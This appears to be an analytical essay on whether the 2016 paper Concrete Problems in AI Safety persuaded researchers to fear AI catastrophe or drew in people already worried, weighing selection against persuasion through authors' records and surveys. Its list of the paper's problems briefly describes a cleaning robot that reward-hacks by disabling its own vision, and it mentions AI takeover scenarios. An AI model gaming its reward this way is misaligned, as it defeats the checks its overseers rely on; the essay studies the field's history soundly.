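# Did the engineering framing of AI safety change researchers' minds, or recruit people who were already worried?

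## Why counting worried safety researchers does not show that anyone was persuaded

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm their designers did not intend. In the early 2010s, the best-known writers on the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. They worked outside machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Many machine learning researchers thought the subject was remote. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute.

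In June 2016 six researchers offered the field another way into the subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when people specify the wrong objective for a system, take too little care over how it learns, or make other mistakes in building it. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. They set out five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

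- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray phone, without asking a person every time.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never with a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
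- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned its methods on a factory floor, and some of them are dangerous in an office.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions superintelligence in its introduction only to set it aside. It argues that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Neither text denies that the extreme scenarios could happen. The paper's conclusion describes the risk of larger accidents as harder to gauge than that of small ones, and says the research should help with both short-term and long-term risks. In the interview with Conn two months later, Amodei went further and said that the same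 problems in a system more powerful than humans would lead to the kind of scenario Bostrom describes. Readers can accept every technical page of the paper whether they think talk of human extinction is absurd or expect extinction within decades.

That breadth is characteristic of what may be called the accident framing, which presents AI safety as the engineering problem of preventing unintended harmful behaviour in machine learning systems, without relying on claims about superintelligence. Many people who now work on safety also have a much larger catastrophic concern, the belief that advanced AI carries a serious chance of disaster on the scale of civilisation or human extinction. One explanation is that researchers took up safety work for the engineering problems, found them interesting, spent time with people who had thought about worse outcomes, and came to share their fear.

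Recruiters did use the engineering framing. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) begins by setting aside superintelligence and "any possible existential risks", and argues from the growing role of poorly understood algorithms in daily life. But an appeal like this shows only how someone hoped to attract researchers, not what those researchers believed when they arrived or came to believe later.

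The rival explanation is that some people who were already worried chose the wording, which then attracted others who were already worried. It has some early support, since the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reports that Amodei and Steinhardt met in 2013 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to the dangers of very advanced AI. Both explanations predict a field full of worried people. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, which interviewed safety researchers, the most common story of an existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI. Such interviews fit either explanation because they record what people think at the time of the interview.

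### Four kinds of entrant

Some people who took up machine learning safety research feared a catastrophe before they encountered the engineering framing, and said so openly. The framing may have given them a job or a research topic, but it cannot have caused their fear.

Other researchers were already worried but kept it to themselves. In a recorded conversation among the co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that several people who wrote the paper later helped build or joined, one co-founder remembers that in 2014 "there were just some things you couldn't say". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". An agenda about reward functions and distributional shift would let worried researchers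 work on safety without mentioning that fear. Someone who took up the agenda in 2017 already worried, but first said so in 2023, would look like a convert to anyone comparing the two dates.

Other researchers were not worried about catastrophe when they started safety work, but became worried while doing it. Only they can be converts, and even they may have been persuaded by something other than the engineering framing.

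The remaining entrants never develop the fear. They work on safety because they want a medical classifier to recognise an unfamiliar scan, or a robot to stop breaking things. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) warns that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers from the field. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a very small fraction of peer-reviewed safety papers up to November 2023 dealt explicitly with extinction, and the rest concerned engineering challenges and cybersecurity. A paper's topic is a poor guide to its author's private expectations, so these counts do not give the number of unworried researchers. They do show that the worried share depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. As an invented example, a narrow definition might yield 200 safety researchers, 120 of them worried. A broader definition might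 add 600 people who work on robustness, 60 of them worried. The worried share would then fall from 60% to 22.5% without anyone changing their mind.

### What a reader of the paper might have changed their mind about

"Concern about AI" combines at least three beliefs: how likely a catastrophe is, whether anyone can do useful work on it now, and how much priority that work deserves over other things. A person can change any one of these beliefs without changing the others.

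The 2016 paper bore most directly on tractability belief, the belief that useful work is possible now. In OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman noted that many machine learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today", and hoped that the five problems would inspire more people to work on safety. Holden Karnofsky, then writing for Open Philanthropy, recommended the paper in a blog post of the same title, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), to anyone who wanted a sense of the "tractability" of reducing risks from advanced AI. He had treated the neglect of the cause and the existence of useful work to be done today as separate judgements in his work there.

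Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term AI fears, praised the authors in the press as "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei said in the interview with Conn that sceptics like Etzioni had objected to the vagueness of the subject and to not knowing how one would work on it, and that the paper had posed the problem in a form that a researcher could write a paper on. If Amodei was right, Etzioni either changed his view of what researchers could do or found that he had never disagreed with this part. His praise does not imply that he now thought a catastrophe more likely.

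Researchers can also agree that safety work should be done without making it a priority themselves. Amodei said in the same conversation that he had never met anyone who thought that nobody should work on unintended behaviour, and that he did not object if even a large fraction of the field left the work to specialists. His fellow guest Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, recalled that when he raised social impacts with other engineers, they told him, in effect, that this was nice and that he should get back to work.

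A researcher in 2015 might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten but see nothing to be done about it. The researcher then reads a paper that presents safety as an engineering problem, switches to safety, and says years later that the paper changed everything. That statement is true, since the paper did change the researcher's career. But the researcher was already worried, so this was not a conversion, if conversion means a lasting change from no concern about catastrophe to concern. A good deal of the sincere testimony about the framing's influence could be of this kind.

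### The arithmetic of the gap

The framing's effect on a researcher is the difference between the views they hold at a given time, having encountered the framing, and the views they would hold at that time if they had never encountered it. Nobody can observe both, so people compare safety researchers with other researchers instead. That comparison mixes the framing's effect with any difference in how worried the two groups would have been without it.

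Let *A* be the share of entrants who are worried today, *B* the share of those same entrants who would be worried today had they never met the framing, and *C* the share of other researchers who are worried. Then

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*).

The left side is the gap a survey would find. The first bracket is the effect of the framing on entrants. The second is selection, the difference that already existed because people with certain views chose to join. The equation holds for any numbers because it only subtracts *B* and adds it back, but no headcount includes *B*.

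Even a large gap in worry between people who enter AI safety and other researchers can be mostly due to selection. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of entrants are worried and 15% of other researchers are, a gap of 45 points. If 55% of the entrants would have been worried without the engineering framing, the framing accounts for 5 points of the gap (60 − 55) and selection for the other 40 (55 − 15). In a field of 200 entrants, 120 would be worried, ten of them because of the framing.

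Different histories could produce the same 60%. In a second history, only 20% of entrants were worried when they arrived, and the share would have stayed there without the framing, so most of the people who are worried today are worried because of the framing. In a third, the share also rose from 20% to 60%, but the cause was something else, such as seeing language models improve year after year, and the rise would have happened even if no one had ever described safety as accident prevention.

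| Invented history | Worried on arrival | Would be worried today without the framing | Worried today | Effect of the framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worried joined | 55% | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| The framing persuaded | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Something else persuaded | 20% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

In the history where something else did the persuading, the second bracket comes to 45 points, but only five of them are selection in the proper sense, a difference that existed on arrival. The other 40 arose afterwards, from a cause that reached entrants and largely missed their colleagues elsewhere. Even a perfect record of what people believed on the day they entered would therefore not show how much of the change was due to the framing. One of the Anthropic co-founders gives a small real example. Shortly before the two began working together, this person heard a colleague, apparently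 Amodei, explain AI in terms of computing power, parameter counts and the number of neurons in the brain, and came away thinking "this stuff is much more serious than I realized". Arguments about scale changed this person's mind about the seriousness of AI, though not necessarily about extinction.

Two further complications can hide an effect. First, the five points in the example are a net figure. The framing might have alarmed 8% of entrants and reassured another 3%, who saw the problems laid out as engineering and decided that engineers would solve them. Second, the framing may also have affected researchers who never entered the field. If three of the 15 points among other researchers came from reading the paper, the comparison group no longer shows how common worry would be without the framing. The 45-point gap then consists of 43 points of selection plus 5 points of effect on entrants,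 minus the 3 points of effect on everyone else.

### Does economics make students selfish?

Research on economics students has faced a similar question for decades. These students tend to behave more selfishly than others in experiments, and critics have blamed the teaching, which models people as pursuing their own gain. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out that selfish students may have chosen economics in the first place. It adds that a class might make students readier to admit selfish motives without changing how they act. Safety researchers may likewise have been worried before they said so, so asking about their fears may not show whether anyone persuaded them.

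Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, avoided both problems by using data from the University of Zurich. Every semester, each student there had to decide whether to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, both or neither. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. Economics students gave to at least one fund in 61.8% of their decisions, compared with 68.7% for other students.

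When students first decided whether to give, before attending any lectures, 68.0% of new economics students gave, compared with 72.8% of other new students. The gap was wider later in the degree, but this is weak evidence that the teaching did harm, because the later students were a different mix of people who had passed their exams. Frey and Meier therefore compared each student only with the same student at other times, using the 7,129 who had changed their decision at least once, and found that further semesters of economics had no statistically significant effect. They also found that most of the gap came from which students chose business economics. Before economics students split into two branches, 61% of the future business economists had given, compared with 73% of the future political economists.

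Frey and Meier conclude that studying economics did not make students less generous, but their tables leave some room for doubt. Students in other subjects became more generous after their first decision and economics students did not, which could be a small early effect of training. Later work has not settled the question. In *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) had 218 Berlin students divide sums of money with strangers, and estimated that selection and training contributed about equally to the selfishness of final-term business students. But they compared different people in the first and final terms, so their estimate assumes that the two groups started out alike.

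The most suggestive result for AI safety comes from the University of Washington, where the registration system asked students each quarter to give $3 to a left-leaning activist group and $3 to a lobby for affordable tuition. According to figures from Yoram Bauman quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function*, about 5% of economics majors gave to the activists, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition lobby, the shares were 10% and almost 15%. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, could compare giving before and after economics classes because they knew when each student had taken them. In Standup Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, Bauman puts the number of students at 8,743 and concedes that a student who stops giving to an activist group may have become better informed, not more selfish.

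Bauman and Rose found that economics majors arrived with the trait, and they found no effect of training on them. They did find an effect of training on students who took economics classes while majoring in something else. If the accident framing worked the same way, most of the researchers it persuaded would be people who read about the cleaning robot and then went back to speech recognition or computer vision. A count of safety researchers would miss them.

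## What the authors and funders of the early agendas had said beforehand

The six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are entrants too, and the engineering framing cannot have converted any of them who already feared a catastrophe. Their earlier statements also help test the suspicion that worried people devised the framing to persuade the rest of the field.

The best evidence of what someone believed before June 2016 is what that person said at the time. A friend's or funder's description is weaker, because friends can overestimate how far they agree. A recollection from years later is weaker still, because the person recalling already knows how things turned out.

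### The record for each author

Amodei first appears in the record on 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He, Steinhardt and Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that day to argue about its strategy. In a summary of the disagreements, MIRI (2014) describes the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the transcript, which MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased before publication, Karnofsky opened by saying that he had often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed to them, so Amodei was evidently not new to the subject.

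Much of the meeting was about how an AI might go wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a system that makes people happy while that is its only way to get smiles, then covers everything in smiley faces once it has more power. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible, since a machine that understood happiness so crudely would probably fail at much else first. Amodei suggested instead that an AI trained in a virtual world might carry mistaken assumptions into the real one. When Yudkowsky objected that this did not sound like "a very world-ending AI", Amodei answered that perhaps many "potentially world-ending AIs" would make such a mistake first and so never threaten anyone. He was repeating Yudkowsky's phrase to give a reason to worry less, though out of context it sounds like an admission of fear.

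Amodei accepted that a very capable machine could in principle pursue a worthless goal, such as making paperclips, and he thought it dangerous for an AI to build people's reactions into its plans. But he left open whether anyone should take seriously "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for the project of building a superintelligence that reliably serves human values. So more than two and a half years before the paper, Amodei knew the arguments for catastrophe well, though it is much less clear that he believed them.

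Amodei spoke more plainly in a July 2017 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said he saw no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, could not destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk" to take seriously, and thought it perhaps more likely than not that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. His concern may have grown between 2013 and 2017, or he may only have become more willing to express it.

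Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science in 2013, shared most of Amodei's doubts at the MIRI meeting. He thought that getting a machine to acquire the right values was "a pretty real problem", but that people would have strong incentives to solve it before AI surpassed them. He went further two years later in an essay for other AI researchers, which Younix reposted with a Chinese translation in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. The essay must date from 2015, since Steinhardt lists China's hack of the US Office of Personnel Management among the events of "this year".

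The essay separates two questions. Does AI deserve the same engineering care as a bridge, and does it need precautions beyond that? Steinhardt's answer to the bridge question was a firm yes. Machine learning models were opaque, hard to break into parts, fragile and poorly understood. He cited a program for recognising names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. On further precautions he wrote, "My tentative answer is yes". He considered only dangers that could materially affect a large fraction of the world's population, and described five:

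- cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI
- cheap autonomous weapons
- a powerful AI that pursues too narrow a goal
- a sudden rise in unemployment
- systems so opaque that people can no longer intervene in them

He thought each was unlikely on its own, but that the total risk might be large. He also expected AI to eventually outperform people at essentially everything, though perhaps not soon, and doubted that humanity would then keep direct influence over its future unless it took specific measures.

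That is a mild form of concern about catastrophe. Steinhardt expected AI to be good for humanity on balance, and his standard for a global catastrophe could include a jump in unemployment that came nowhere near ending civilisation. A year before the 2016 paper, which he co-wrote, his essay also set out the accident framing, under the heading "Ordinary Engineering", beside the case for worrying about catastrophe.

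The evidence about Christiano's views before 2016 comes from other people. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser reported that Christiano was writing up mathematical work from a MIRI workshop held in November 2012. Steinhardt credited him with a question about how a machine with unlimited computing power could learn a goal that nobody had spelled out for it. In the 2015 essay, Steinhardt thanked Christiano for comments and cited three of his posts from that year. Taylor (2016) cites an argument Christiano made in 2015 that if the methods for keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions stop working as the systems become more intelligent, a gap will open between what people can do safely and what they can do efficiently. Christiano spent years on such questions, some of that time with MIRI, so he probably did not think the danger was negligible. This is an inference from his work, though,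 and none of these sources quotes him on how likely he thought a disaster was.

Olah first appears in the record in May 2016, a month before the paper, in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky (2016) named Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They were also the technical advisers he had talked to most often about when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The three advisers and three other researchers were drafting a list of the main unsolved problems in AI. Karnofsky wrote that their views, taken together, pointed to a chance of 10% or more that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

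Karnofsky's post is about timing, and he expressly left out risks. Someone can expect an AI revolution by 2036 and also expect it to go well. Olah opened the announcement of the paper by calling AI likely to be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial for humanity", which he could have written whether or not he was worried.

There is even less evidence of what Schulman and Mané believed. The MIRI transcript, Steinhardt's essay and Karnofsky's posts don't include their views on catastrophe. They might have been among the three other researchers in Karnofsky's group, whom he didn't name. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that all six authors had "thought a little bit" about the problem before they decided to write, but the problem he was describing was unpredictable failure in neural networks. Schulman and Steinhardt also helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues,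 2021), a later agenda addressed to the same field, but that is poor evidence of what Schulman believed in 2015.

| Author | Earliest dated evidence | Whose words | Catastrophic concern before June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2013 | His own, edited | Unclear: he knew the arguments and doubted several |
| Olah | May 2016 | Karnofsky's | Not established: the evidence concerns timing |
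| Steinhardt | October 2013; essay in 2015 | His own | Yes, tentatively, in the essay |
| Christiano | October 2013 | Muehlhauser's and Steinhardt's | Probable, judging by his work |
| Schulman | July 2017 | Amodei's recollection | Not established |
| Mané | July 2017 | Amodei's recollection | Not established |

This evidence doesn't show that all six people who wrote the paper already feared an AI catastrophe, or that the engineering approach converted Schulman or Mané.

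### Friends and technical advisers

In June 2016, Open Philanthropy disclosed that four of the paper's authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organisation, without saying which four. Karnofsky's post from the previous month accounts for three, and Christiano is the obvious guess for the fourth.

Karnofsky wrote that the advisers' estimates were an important reason he believed there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that he would not have given the cause such high priority without this belief. He acknowledged that the advisers, three early-career researchers who were all his friends, were not a representative sample. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he listed among his reservations the danger of an "echo chamber" formed by his closest advisers and the effective altruism community.

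Open Philanthropy was also interested in catastrophic risks before the paper existed. Karnofsky said in January 2014 that he was interested in global catastrophic risks (Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, 2014). By the time GiveWell published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), it had been discussing the topic informally for several years. In May 2016 Karnofsky, whose views had changed a good deal by then, wrote that an accident with transformative AI could become a global catastrophe, although he did not think this very likely overall. Open Philanthropy recommended the paper a month later, but this is not evidence that the paper had persuaded anyone, because the organisation already took the danger seriously and was praising its own advisers' work.

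In his companion post, Karnofsky also gave several reasons to work on technical problems right away. The solutions might reduce the risk of accidents with later systems, or lead to methods that would. The work might clarify what properties people should want AI systems to have. It might also build a community of people who would eventually work on the longer-term risks, something he thought would be "difficult to do in the absence of concrete technical challenges". He thought a larger field could be worth having even if the particular research he funded proved useless. After the 2016 paper came out, he added a link to it in the passage on technical challenges.

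This is an argument for recruitment, but Karnofsky did not say whether he expected the recruits to change their minds. They might come to fear a catastrophe after some years of working on reward functions, or they might keep the opinions they arrived with and have the right skills when more dangerous systems appeared. His plan could succeed either way.

In the months before Karnofsky's post, Open Philanthropy also asked 35 AI researchers whom it did not know well for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. Most had not spent much time thinking about risks from advanced AI, but they seemed broadly supportive of the funder's views and plans, and there were fewer strong sceptics than Karnofsky had expected. This is rare evidence of opinion in the field just before the paper appeared, but it is not very reliable. A few prominent researchers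 whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and people have reason to be agreeable to someone who may soon be funding their field. If the impression was right, many researchers were closer to indifferent than hostile, and a paper that gave them something to work on faced less resistance than Ng's remark about Mars would suggest.

### What the authors were trying to change

How to win over academics had already come up at the 2013 meeting, where Karnofsky advised starting with the danger. He said MIRI should convince researchers in Steinhardt's field that friendly AI was a real concern, and get them to be careful and to work on it. He also argued that academics could do good work on the subject even if, unlike effective altruists, they did not choose their problems by importance. Yudkowsky doubted that academics would listen. He highly valued a puzzle in mathematical logic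 about self-modifying programs, partly because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on" it, though he admitted that it might not matter for building AI. Amodei told him that looking for such problems was the wrong approach. He said that if MIRI explained in ordinary English why people should care and what needed solving, researchers were clever enough to do the rest.

The 2016 paper describes its problems in plain English, as Amodei had recommended, and they are small enough for a stranger to start on, as Yudkowsky had wanted. It mostly leaves out the case that very advanced AI is dangerous, which Karnofsky had wanted MIRI to make first.

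In the August 2016 interview with Conn, Amodei explained how he had become interested in AI safety. He first described a speech recognition system that was trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers and worked very well on similar recordings but terribly on accented or noisy ones. At Google he saw the aftermath of a photo classifier that had labelled Black people as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, because such systems can control physical things. "That's kind of where my interest in AI safety started", he said. He later brought up Bostrom and Yudkowsky as writers from outside machine learning whose work he had known for a while and found thought-provoking.

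He did not mention that he had spent hours arguing with Yudkowsky in person in 2013, while he was still a biophysicist. Both accounts can be true, because seeing a neural network transcribe someone's accent badly can easily start an interest in the reliability of such systems. But we can't conclude from the interview that he was interested in the engineering problems before he thought about catastrophe. In 2017 he gave Wiblin the example of an AGI that is trained in a simulation and then put into the real world, to show what distributional shift, the fifth problem in the paper, might look like in the long term. He had put very nearly the same case to Yudkowsky four years earlier.

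In the 2017 interview, Amodei also told Wiblin that the "explicit strategy" had been to stop treating short-term and long-term safety as rival topics. He wanted to find problems that occur in both weak and powerful systems, study them in the weak ones, and update the methods as the systems improved. As he described it, this was a strategy for doing research, though the phrase makes the paper sound like a campaign. The strategy would make sense even for someone who worked alone and never tried to recruit anybody.

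Amodei also had an audience in mind. He said that many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines maliciously rising up against their makers, or worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. He considered this "a silly state of affairs" and advised against bringing AGI into every other sentence. Choosing words for their effect on an audience is strategic framing, even if the speaker also thinks they are accurate. But Amodei wanted these readers to recognise safety as a normal research topic, not to expect a disaster.

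OpenAI had about 55 staff, three or four of whom did technical safety work. Amodei said that most of his colleagues there were worried about the issues or at least thought them worth considering, but that many doubted whether anyone could usefully work on safety yet. "I've been trying to change that with Concrete Problems", he said, and with a newer paper in which a system learned its goals from people's choices between pairs of video clips. So he was trying to change their beliefs about whether safety work was tractable, and to offer the many who already had some concern a way to act on it.

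Their reactions, as Amodei reported them, suggest the same thing. Some told him that they now saw how safety work could be done. Others said that this was ordinary machine learning and that they did not see its connection to AGI. That complaint would be odd from anyone who came for the engineering, but it makes sense from people who were already thinking about AGI and wanted to know what a video-game experiment had to do with it. Amodei responded by writing another paper to make the connection clearer. So within OpenAI, at least, some of the persuading involved convincing people with long-term worries that present-day engineering was relevant, whereas in the conversion story the engineering leads people to the worries.

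### Sincere and tactical at once

This does not show that the authors privately preferred the arguments they left out. Amodei told Wiblin he had been unhappy that the AI safety community talked about AGI in terms of abstract utility functions and incentives, relied on assumptions it did not discuss, and gave researchers nothing to act on. He spoke of "a magic of empiricism", because long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality. The blogger jefftk (2017) recorded the same opinion that month in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. In this view, safety research should be worth doing as machine learning even for someone who ignores the long term, because this keeps the research grounded and provides feedback.

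In a 2013 conversation with MIRI, Amodei and Steinhardt made much the same objections, according to the transcript. They had no paper to promote yet and no sceptical machine learning researchers in the room to reassure, so it is hard to dismiss these remarks as justification after the event. Both already thought that the abstract approach was poor science. Steinhardt thought that talk of "rational agents" presupposed too much about what AI would look like, and defended statistical methods against Yudkowsky's preference for something closer to proof. Amodei kept asking what people could learn by inspecting a system's internal state.

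Amodei also told Wiblin that if the work turned out to be mostly ordinary machine learning, with no bearing on AGI, he would be "pretty happy in that world", and people would work on safety later, when they could. He would presumably have minded more if he had been using the research only to attract people to AGI safety.

The clearest case of strategic framing is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which came five years after the 2016 paper. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, wrote in comments published by the Alignment Newsletter that it was aimed at the machine learning community. He wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety. He thought philosophical arguments about alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would not achieve this, so he would try "winning them over with interesting problems" and making safety work prestigious. He and his co-authors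 avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and they hinted at existential risks or left them implicit, though Hendrycks added that he would have enjoyed discussing those risks at length. He also thought that researchers who had not learned to deal with existing risks would be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones, which is close to Karnofsky's 2016 argument.

Hendrycks also had sincere reasons. He argued that many of the relevant problems are easier to study in mainstream deep learning than in the toy environments some safety researchers preferred, and that safety needs thousands of people making small improvements. His 2021 comments don't establish what Amodei and Olah intended in 2016, because he didn't work on the 2016 paper. The comments are also his own, not those of Steinhardt and Schulman, who worked on both that paper and the 2021 one.

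### How far a statement made for an audience can be trusted

A statement is better evidence of a person's beliefs when someone with different beliefs would be less likely to make it. Suppose an author is equally likely to be worried or unworried about catastrophe. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 90% of worried authors and all unworried authors would leave extinction out of a paper for machine learning researchers. If the paper leaves it out, the chance that its author is worried falls only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 / (0.9 + 1)). Such an omission is therefore very weak evidence of what an author believes, and the same is true of most of what Olah, Schulman and Mané put their names to in June 2016.

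If one worried author in five would write about global catastrophe for those same readers, but only one unworried author in a hundred would, then an essay that does so raises the chance that its author was worried from 50% to about 95%, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01). Steinhardt's 2015 essay is this kind of evidence, because he was a doctoral student telling his own field something that much of it thought faintly ridiculous. Amodei's doubts in 2013 deserve to be taken at face value for the same reason, because he expressed them to people who would have preferred him to agree.

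Hendrycks's comments should be discounted somewhat in the other direction. People who read a newsletter about alignment want to hear that a paper on robustness and monitoring will help to prevent extinction, and he explained to them how work on each of its problems would. He had an incentive to make the paper sound more like a plan for reducing existential risk than it may have been while he was writing it. Amodei discussed strategy in 2017 for a similar audience, on a podcast for people who want their careers to do the most good.

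Even after every discount, these statements describe only the people who made them. A worried author can write a paper that worries nobody, particularly if it leaves out what worries the author, and an author who isn't trying to persuade anyone can still start a reader thinking about where reward hacking leads in a system far more capable than a cleaning robot. Amodei made that connection himself when he talked to Wiblin in 2017, and a reader of the paper could have made it unaided, but only the readers can report how many did.

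## How researchers say their views changed, checked against dates

Several interviewers and one funder have asked people in AI safety how they came to the field. Respondents mostly credit books, friends and organisations that were already concerned about catastrophe, and hardly any mention the engineering agenda. These accounts are weaker evidence than they look, because the interviewers mostly talked to people from one community and people remember their former opinions badly.

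### What entrants credit

Peter Barnett interviewed eleven safety researchers for *How to become an AI safety researcher*. All eleven were at least familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, a movement focused on clear reasoning that formed largely around Yudkowsky's online writing, and most were active in one or both. Three named *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines that outthink people, as especially important to their decision to work on safety, and three named material from 80,000 Hours. Barnett points out that *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on the subject when these people became interested, so its prominence partly reflects a lack of alternatives.

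Some of the eleven had come across the idea of an AI catastrophe long before the 2016 paper. Justin Shovelain began reading about it around 2003 and chose his university courses with existential risk in mind. Ramana Kumar started reading LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, in 2008. William Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and effective altruist writing as a student, then took a master's degree and spent a year and a half at Google improving his machine learning skills before he began safety work. He had read about the dangers before he learned the engineering, though his CV alone would suggest a Google engineer who drifted into safety. Having read about the danger does not mean that these researchers were already worried about it.

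Barnett took the idea for the project from *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast featuring two engineers who had recently entered the field. One of them, Daniel Ziegler, had left a doctorate at Stanford for OpenAI's safety team, after preparing for the interview with a list of 50 key papers on reinforcement learning. He also had an offer from MIRI, which gave him a choice between two organisations that the hosts described as focused on "the global problem that most concerns him". Yet he described the work in terms of safe exploration and systems that pursue their objectives robustly, much as the 2016 paper does, and a listener who heard only that part could easily take him for a recruit to the engineering agenda.

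The other guest, Catherine Olsson, had always wanted to study something at the intersection of minds and machines. She found her neuroscience doctorate solitary and slow, and looked for a way back into software. These reasons for working on AI didn't involve fear of a catastrophe. But when she gave advice to listeners from effective altruism, she assumed that they had worried about AI's dangers before doing any engineering ("maybe you've read Superintelligence, whatever your first intro was"). She warned them that such abstractions were far removed from the systems people were building, and told them to take a small practical step into machine learning.

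A larger body of testimony comes from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of 217 people who were doing, or interested in, "longtermist" work, meaning work intended to improve the long-run future. Open Philanthropy chose people it expected to do a lot of good. Rose (2021) explains in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that the selection also favoured people who were heavily engaged with effective altruism. The respondents included technical AI researchers, but also people headed for policy, community building and global priorities research.

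Open Philanthropy first asked respondents for a short account of how they had come to this work. They then brainstormed everything since their early teens that had increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with people of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important factors. Next they rated 34 listed organisations, writings and meeting places, and chose the three that had helped them most.

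Respondents named 867 top factors in all. Between 45% and 50% were clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas, and the rest ranged from an altruistic temperament to "my mom". Where respondents named a particular organisation, person, piece of writing or group, about 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to people they had dealt with directly, 15% to writings and 10% to meetups and similar groups. Among writers, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer stood out. Open Philanthropy's list left out no influence in or near effective altruism that many respondents named in their open answers. The closest was the blog Wait But Why, which mattered to just a few people.

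These figures suggest that contact with people and organisations helped this group more than reading did. They are weak evidence of what made anyone afraid of AI, because Open Philanthropy asked what had made people more useful. Someone who had feared a catastrophe since 2005 could truthfully rank OpenAI first because it gave them a job. OpenAI scored much better when the analysts gave extra weight to respondents with promising careers, because its employees tended to get a high weight and to rate it well.

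The wording of the questions also changed the answers. Open Philanthropy, which ran the survey and knew who had written each response, came first or second among the 34 when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they thought of names unaided. In a closer look at 50 responses, about a fifth of respondents named one organisation, writing or meeting place among the most important factors in their lives, but a few pages later chose another over it that they had not included among those factors. If people's answers about their influences can change within one questionnaire, we shouldn't rely heavily on any single mention of a book or paper.

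### Readers who stayed unmoved

None of these collections can include a researcher who read and agreed with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but gave no further thought to extinction. Barnett looked for people already working on safety, and warns about survivorship bias. Open Philanthropy looked for people likely to do well in longtermist careers. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and acknowledges that everyone he approached accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk.

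Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 machine learning researchers read the 2016 paper closely, and that it led either 20 or 400 of them to fear a catastrophe and take up safety work. An interviewer who found eleven of these converts would hear the same kind of story in either case, although the paper would have persuaded 1% of its readers in one and 20% in the other. Such stories can show that some people entered the field this way, but not how many read the paper and weren't persuaded. Similarly, three of Barnett's eleven credit *Superintelligence*, but we learn nothing from them about readers who thought it was silly.

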